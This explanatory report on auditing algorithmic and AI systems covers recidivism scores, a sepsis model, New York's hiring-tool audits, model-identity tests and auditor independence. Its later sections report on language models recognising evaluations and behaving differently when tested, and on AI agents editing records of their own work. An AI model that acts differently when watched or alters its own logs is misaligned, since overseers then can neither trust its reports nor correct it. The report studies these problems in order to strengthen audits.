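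Both findings can be true because of how the measures are related. Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants. The groups differ only in the share who reoffend, called the base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Those the tool flags (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone the tool flags, if 60% of flags are right | 542 | 433 |
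| Flagged defendants who don't reoffend | 217 | 173 |
| All defendants who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In general, let p be the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates. The share of the group that the tool flags correctly is p(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the tool flags wrongly, and dividing by the share who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

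FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same predictive value for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive and false-negative rates can't both match across the groups unless it makes no false positives. In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the predictive values and false-negative rates were equal, this difference in base rates would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

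A developer can choose which measure to equalise but can't equalise all of them. If the tool in the table had a false-positive rate of 36 per cent and a false-negative rate of 35 per cent in both groups, its predictive value would be 64 per cent in group A and 55 per cent in group B. A judge who treated all flags alike would then be ignoring the higher risk among flagged people in group A. The developer could instead keep the predictive value at 60 per cent and lower group A's false-positive rate to 29 per cent, but the tool would then miss 57 per cent of the people in group A who reoffend.

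The choice affects defendants. Chouldechova analyses a hypothetical rule under which everyone flagged as high risk gets the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. If the two sentences differ by 12 months, the false-positive rates in the table mean that people in group A who would not have reoffended serve, on average, 1.7 months more than their counterparts in group B.

An auditor can report all of these numbers, but statistics can't determine which inequality is worse. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. So a court or legislature has to choose the audit's measure. A developer that chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that its tool passes.

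### How race entered the score

ProPublica also examined whether race affected the scores themselves. It fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes, and found that Black defendants got higher scores even after it allowed for age, sex and criminal history.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated the regression and got a similar result, but rejected the conclusion. The regression assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, as Northpointe's documentation indicated. To test this, they looked at defendants with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one, since these people should have the lowest possible score for their age. Those scores would lie on a straight line if the documentation were right, but they fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33,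 0.032 a year from then until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

The shape of the curve matters because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. A regression that fits a straight line to a curved relationship can attribute some of the effect of age to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues used several methods to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. In one method, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They suggest that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are accounted for.

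They couldn't confirm this, however, because they had none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that are used to calculate the scores. One question asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, which they consider a direct proxy for socioeconomic status. They also had to assume that the score was a sum of separate terms. They acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers can check such hypotheses, since the formula is secret. Their evidence against ProPublica's regression is stronger than their evidence for their own account of race.

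The disparity in false-positive rates remains whichever account is right, but its meaning is debatable. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. An auditor with the formula could have determined directly how age entered the score and whether the employment questions acted as a proxy for race.

Results for many people also can't show whether the tool scored one person correctly. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was refused parole after someone entered his details incorrectly. He found the mistake, but without the formula he couldn't show that it had changed his score.

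### A sepsis model in other people's hospitals

Hospitals can check a vendor's accuracy figure against results from their own patients. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

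The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases with a predictive value of 12 per cent, according to a summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of stays. At these rates, the model would have flagged about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis in every 1,000 stays, along with about 170 without it.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An auditor who checked only Epic's calculations would have confirmed a figure that was of little use to doctors.

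The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUROCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and which each hospital could fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. They set the cut-off in each health system so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they counted.

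| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Predictive value | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 35 |

This time the vendor's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. In every system, the new version also beat the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

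A model can have a good AUROC even if most of its alerts are wrong. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The same relation between base rates and predictive value was behind the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. The cut-offs varied so much that a hospital using another's cut-off could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

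The test also left out some of the hardest patients. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. They made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there instead of 60.

### New York's compulsory audits

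New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of what happens when a government requires audits of results. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent "bias audit" of the tool every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

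The audits measure impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor compares each group's selection rate if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scores above the median if the tool gives scores. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

The median can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose half of each group scores above it, giving a perfect ratio of 1, but the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent. If 8 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of the other get interviews, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25. The audits also don't measure error rates, because the auditor doesn't have to find out who would have done the job well.

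For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for software that another can use without one. Without inside knowledge, nobody can tell whether a missing report was legally required, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

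Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers with low ratios have reason to hide them. A low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published ratios are clearly not a fair sample of hiring tools, though the auditors' accounts don't prove that employers published selectively.

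Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This figure counts audits instead of ratios, so it and the earlier finding can both be true. An audit that reports 20 or 30 ratios, some for small groups, has many chances to include a low one.

Some of the audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The law lets several employers pool their data, even across different jobs, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from that employer. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, as 16 per cent of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which favours no group but provides no evidence about the tool. Auditors may also leave out certain time periods if they disclose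 the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Pooling results from different jobs can hide large disparities. Suppose a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women for warehouse work, and the reverse for office work. If all four groups of applicants are the same size, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job but 1 when the jobs are pooled. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

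In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff also looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The students couldn't resolve those cases either.

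The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits itself. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and had made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the department's expansion nor the new law changes what a bias audit has to measure.

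The legal significance of a low ratio is also disputed. The federal Justice Department has accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission of breaking civil rights law with guidelines that pressured employers to consider race, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. Fourteen state attorneys general maintain in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the law still forbids practices with an unjustified disparate impact, even if unintended. An auditor can calculate the same ratio under either view, but an employer can't be sure what legal consequences a low one will have.

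### People whose group nobody recorded

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who is in each one, and many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the New York audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

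Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to this group and was rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. In the earlier example, the less selected group had 500 applicants and 85 selections. If another 100 applicants had no recorded group, the less selected group's rate could range from 14 to 31 per cent. With the other group's rate held at 20 per cent, the impact ratio could range from 0.71 to 1.54.

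By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the New York audits could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows which of these applicants it selected. If it selected 18 of the 100, the group's selection rate must lie between 85/582 and 103/518, and the impact ratio between 0.73 and 0.99. That still doesn't show whether the tool meets the 0.8 line, but it rules out that the tool strongly favours this group. A published audit could easily include the number of these applicants who were selected.

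### Outcomes that nobody observes

Better records can solve the problem of missing groups, but they can't include outcomes that the decision prevented. A rejected job applicant has no performance review at that company, and a refused borrower has no loan to repay.

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications, approves 6,000 and refuses 4,000. Of the approved borrowers, 5,700 repay and 300 default, so the auditor knows that 5 per cent of them defaulted. But the auditor can't calculate the false-positive rate, the share of good customers the lender refused, because nobody knows how many of the 4,000 would have repaid. If none would have, the rate is zero. If all would have, it is 4,000/9,700, or 41 per cent. For the same reason, the false-negative rate, the share of defaulters the lender approved, could be anything from 7 to 100 per cent. An auditor who compared these rates between ethnic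 groups would therefore be guessing.

The sepsis tests had a subtler version of this problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed did not count against the model. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case, which would make the model look more accurate. They checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant change. But every hospital had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without alerts.

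The lender's auditor could look for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere and see whether they repaid. But another lender approved those people, so they are probably safer than the rest. Approving a random sample of refused applicants, which would also improve the lender's training data, would provide much better evidence. If the lender approved 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants at random and 150 repaid, the auditor could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that between 69 and 81 per cent of all the refused applicants would have repaid. The possible range for the false-positive rate would shrink from 0–41 per cent to about 33–36 per cent, at a cost to the lender of 50 bad loans.

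## Whether the audited system is the one in use

The lender's sixth claim is that the model the auditor examined is the one now in use. The audit's other findings apply to today's customers only if this is true. But the claim is too narrow, because it covers only the model. Lending decisions also depend on the cut-off that turns a score into a decision, the code that fills in missing entries, the credit reports the lender buys and the staff who can overrule a refusal. If the lender uses a language model, they also depend on the standing instructions that go with every application.

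Changing the cut-off can be enough to invalidate an audit, even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the lender refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 10 per cent when the auditor tested the system. It approved 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 600 of 1,000 from another, an impact ratio of 0.86. Then a recession begins, the lender lowers the cut-off to 5 per cent, and it approves 300 from the first group and 210 from the second. The ratio is now 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule, and the error rates in the audit report are also out of date.

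Safeguards and instructions also affect whether the audited system is the one in use. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Each section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) names the version tested. The company also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, where the standing instructions include safety guidance.

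People can change how the system works without changing its files. If underwriters overturned one in ten of the model's refusals during the audit but now, with half the staff, overturn one in a hundred, applicants the model refuses are less likely to get a loan.

### Fingerprints, release records and replays

During the audit, the auditor can compute and keep fingerprints of the weights, the code, the cut-off and any instructions. Months later, someone can recompute them from the files on the live server. A match shows that the files are the same, but not that they are handling the applications, since the lender could leave the audited files in place and send the applications to another system. Attestation by secure hardware can help show whether the audited files are the ones in use.

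A signed release record helps to date a change. Whenever the lender puts a new version into service, an employee signs a list of its fingerprints, with the date and the reason. But the record covers only changes that go through the release process, and a manager may be able to bypass that process by editing a cut-off in a settings file.

With a small scoring model, the auditor can also replay real decisions by picking 3,000 recent ones at random, setting aside any that staff overruled, and running the same applications through the audited copy. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same application, so even one mismatch needs an explanation. If about 3,000 decisions all match, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the share of decisions the audited version would have made differently.

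### Comparing a service with a reference model

A language model on another company's computers is harder to check. The customer can't see the weights, and the model chooses its words partly at random, so two different replies don't prove that there are two models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of replies:

1. The auditor sends the service about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten replies to each.
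2. The auditor collects as many replies from a reference, which can be a copy of the model's published weights or the same service at an earlier date.
3. For any two replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token.
4. The auditor averages these counts and calculates the distance between the two sets.
5. The auditor works out how often chance would produce so large a distance, for instance by repeatedly comparing the reference with itself.

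distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

Suppose two replies from the same source, whether the service or the reference, agree in 12 places on average. If a reply from the service and one from the reference also agree in 12 places on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they agree in only 9, it is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

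Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4 per cent. They then audited 31 commercial services from nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. All the services offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and one of these differed about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would have.

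A difference doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because the company may have compressed the weights or misconfigured something. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the replies. Liang co-founded another company in the test, Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this, and shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

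### Partial swaps and honest variation

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a provider can hide the swap by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and using the real model for those. They found that asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because models could give their family name but rarely their size or precision. Software trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than chance at telling the original from a compressed version. The probabilities a model gives to each word are stronger evidence, but many providers don't reveal them.

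A test strict enough to catch a small swap may also flag an honest provider, because providers choose their own settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and seldom document them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on the idea that a change of settings shifts all the replies together, whereas a partial swap adds a few odd ones. The test measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for any shift in the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still unusually surprising.

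With 200 requests, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest services. When the researchers swapped one reply in ten, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared the two. In 79 to 99 per cent of audits, the new test also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions, which is useful to an auditor who wants to check the whole system.

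When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the test never had more than a 7 per cent chance of detecting it in long replies. This weakness matters because an old version that someone forgot to replace is probably one of the most common reasons an identity claim is false. The test requires a copy of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Estimates of how much a provider has swapped can also be far off. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that estimated the swapped share at 53 per cent when it was actually 100.

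Some of the worst discrepancies come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed an identity check based on each model's characteristic way of answering. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. These sellers are not typical suppliers, but a clinic that bought access from one could have relied on test results for a far better model than the one it was using. Zhang and colleagues add that passing the checks in one period doesn't establish that a service will stay the same.

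### Audits of the whole system

System-integration audits examine how a model works with the products and people around it, which none of these comparisons covers. Davis and colleagues found 58 such audits in an August 2026 review. They open the review with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. They cite several causes, including an update to the aircraft's control software that went into service without adequate review.

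The audits in the review look for faults that arise when parts of a system interact. Software might garble patient records on their way to a diagnostic model, doctors might misread the model's advice, or one AI system's summaries might distort another's risk estimates. Some audits cover less than their stated scope. One was meant to examine systems for detecting melanoma but measured only the models' accuracy.

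Only a quarter of the audits discuss involving outside vendors, and nearly 75 per cent take an internal approach. Davis and colleagues attribute this partly to insiders' access to the data and the model. But an internal auditor at the lender can't see what its suppliers do. If one company provides the language model and another the credit reports, either could change its product without notice, and the lender's own files would look the same. The review covers literature only up to November 2024, so practice may have improved since.

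### How long an audit stays valid

A system can also drift, or go out of date without any change to its parts, because the applicants change or learn what the lender looks for. Retraining the model on newer records may correct the drift, but it produces a new model that nobody has audited. New York's crime laboratory made a similar mistake when it changed its DNA software after validating it.

The advantages of a dated certificate are that it is cheap, everyone knows what it covers, and the auditor leaves when the work is done. The alternative, continuous monitoring as proposed by Vadlamani and colleagues, can detect a change in approval rates or in the mix of applicants within days, though a change in default rates takes months to show.

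Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the auditor checks the impact ratio once a month, and each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. A stricter test would reduce that figure but take longer to detect a real change.

Mei and colleagues paid less than 16 cents per audit for queries, so a daily comparison would cost under $60 a year, plus computing time. Staff would probably cost far more, because someone has to collect the outcomes, investigate every alarm and decide whether it matters.

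Monitoring can also threaten the auditor's independence. An auditor who spends all year with the lender's staff, helps them interpret alarms and suggests a new cut-off will soon be checking their own advice. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. As a compromise, the lender could run the monitor and an outside auditor could inspect it unannounced. The certificate could also give customers something more useful than an expiry date by listing the events that end it, such as new weights, a different cut-off, a change of supplier or a large shift in who applies.

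### When a model can recognise a test

Even the system in use may behave differently during an audit. Vadlamani and colleagues mention that Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. Some language models can tell tests from real use without being programmed to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but Anthropic has since released several newer models, so current models may well do better.

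Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The evidence is mixed on whether models act on what they notice. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which altering models' sense of being tested changed their safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

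An auditor can't rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of being tested and didn't always put it into words. Asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal what it noticed while answering. White-box access may help, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of the difference between tests and real use in the activations of every model it examined.

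Suppose a model fails one request in 100 in real use but never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, an auditor who runs 3,000 will see about six failures, all from the 600 it didn't recognise, and estimate the failure rate at 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Running more tests would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong estimate. A clean result therefore supports only the conclusion that the model behaves well in situations it may take for tests. For this reason, Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and murder, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

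More realistic tests would help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that it may be impossible to stop models from recognizing some tests. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet, so a model can tell from the task itself that it is being tested.

Although the lender's scoring formula can't detect an audit, the lender could recognise the auditor's account and apply the audited formula to it, while applying a different one to everyone else. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists some defences, such as hiding the audit queries in a larger set or checking the answers against an independent source. Replaying past decisions is a better defence where possible, because the lender made them before anyone knew which ones the auditor would pick, but it relies on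 the lender to keep honest records.

### What makes a log trustworthy

For an auditor to replay a decision, its entry in the lender's log must include the application as the system received it, the fingerprint of the version that scored it, the cut-off, the score, the decision and any change by staff. An auditor can't check an entry that contains only "refused, 3 March".

The lender can make later tampering visible by chaining the entries. Each one includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering a refusal from March changes every fingerprint after it. The lender could still rewrite the whole chain undetected, unless it sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every evening. A rewritten chain then won't match the fingerprints the auditor already holds.

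Chaining doesn't stop anyone from writing a false entry in the first place or leaving out a real one. To detect either, the auditor needs records that the lender doesn't control. Bank statements show how many loans the lender paid out, but not how many applicants it refused. If the lender buys a credit report on every applicant, the credit bureau's invoices give a count of applications. Suppose the bureau billed for 10,000 reports and the log holds 9,600 applications. The auditor can then ask about the other 400 applicants and, if the lender agrees, get their names from the bureau.

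AI agents can sometimes edit the records of their own work, as they did in the OpenAI case, so a separate program that the agents can't access should log their actions.

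## Who audits, who pays and what the law requires

An auditor who replays 3,000 of a lender's decisions and finds 40 mismatches has reasons to understate them in the report if the lender chose the auditor, pays the bill and may want another audit next year.

### Five parts of independence

An auditor can be independent of the auditee in some ways and dependent in others. For the lender, the parts look like this:

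| Part | How the lender could influence the auditor | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | It sounds out several firms and hires the most lenient | A regulator assigns the auditor |
| Payment | It pays more for a clean report, or too little to cover the tests | A flat fee from a common fund |
| Scope | It offers the loan model for audit but not the one that chases late payers | The auditor decides what to examine |
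| Freedom to publish | Its contract lets it withhold a bad report | The law requires publication |
| Future business | It hints at next year's audit, or a consulting job | Limits on repeat audits and other services |

In the OpenAI investigation, METR's researchers were largely independent of OpenAI in how they were paid, but not in how they were selected or what they could publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that the wish to keep future business, which can include access as well as fees, can put pressure on assessors to avoid harsh findings. The strength of this pressure depends on the assessor. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with AI developers would be a setback for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. The same loss would probably threaten the existence of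 a firm that depends on audit fees.

An audit's narrow scope is easy to overlook because the report can be accurate and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines a company's safest product but not a riskier internal system.

Rules that protect auditors' independence can exclude the people who know most. An accountant with no ties to the lender may not know how to test for a proxy, while a data scientist who left the lender last month would quickly find the weak spots. This is a serious problem for the most advanced AI, where Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation at specialised organisations, and many experts own shares in the companies that develop it. They propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the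 auditee. Recent employees could still work under a lead auditor on a narrow technical task.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what auditor independence achieves comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

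The system had strict rules on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the required sampling and laboratory analysis cost up to about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

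The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
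4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, they subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the difference by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the repeat readings, and averaged the results across pollutants. An auditor whose readings matched the repeats scored zero, and one who reported less pollution than the engineers found scored below zero.

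Under the old system, auditors' pollution readings were 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and many fell just under the legal limit. Repeat visits showed that 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

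Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported pollution more truthfully when their income didn't depend on the plant they were auditing, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together and applied the fourth to every plant in the new system. Higher pay alone seems unlikely to explain the results. By their estimate, doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new system paid only about 21,000 more. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients, even with repeat visits.

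In 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, a reform that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* attributes to the experiment.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment depended on a second team being able to measure the same thing, which is also possible for some claims about AI. Two auditors who receive the same 10,000 lending decisions should calculate the same approval rates, and a second auditor can replay decisions through a stored copy of the model. A regulator could repeat a fifth of such audits fairly cheaply. An auditor who falsified one report would then have a 20 per cent chance of having it checked, and one who falsified four would have a 59 per cent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8⁴).

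Comparing auditors' findings is less informative when they search for unknown flaws, because honest auditors can search the same model and find different things. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests exposed a planted behaviour in 58 per cent of runs. If two honest auditors each independently had that chance of success, only one of them would find the flaw about half the time (2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.49). A regulator who punished every such disagreement would often be punishing auditors for bad luck.

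One remedy is to secretly plant faults and check whether auditors report them. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman (2012) on contracts that use this kind of test, but they used repeat readings instead because pollution varies by itself. An AI regulator could give auditors altered copies of a lender's model, some with a known fault, and record how often each auditor reports it. One miss would be weak evidence, but an auditor who missed 18 faults out of 20 when others missed eight would need to explain the difference. The regulator still couldn't be sure whether that auditor was lenient or incompetent, though this may not matter much for deciding whom to certify.

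Random assignment also requires enough auditors and auditees. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. There are enough lenders and employers for a similar system, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and few auditors could examine those models.

The fall in pollution also depended on enforcement. Gujarat's regulator punished serious violations, sometimes by ordering a plant's electricity cut off, so an accurate report had consequences. Where enforcement is as weak as New York's has been for hiring tools, better audits might produce more accurate reports without changing the tools. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The finding that probably carries over best is that certified auditors with established methods still filed false reports under the old system, when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

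### The American laws of 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Illinois had enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July. The details below come from the enacted texts, as published by CalMatters (*SB 813* and *AB 1405*, both 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

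| | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register | Large frontier developers, every year |
| What the auditor checks | The risks of a system, by methods the auditor proposes | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Act's rules on catastrophic risk |
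| Training data or decision logic | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Can the auditee pay? | Yes, but not according to the result | Yes, if the pay is reasonable | Yes, but not according to the result |
| Who gets the findings | Not specified | The auditee | The public and the state, with redactions |
| Main date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

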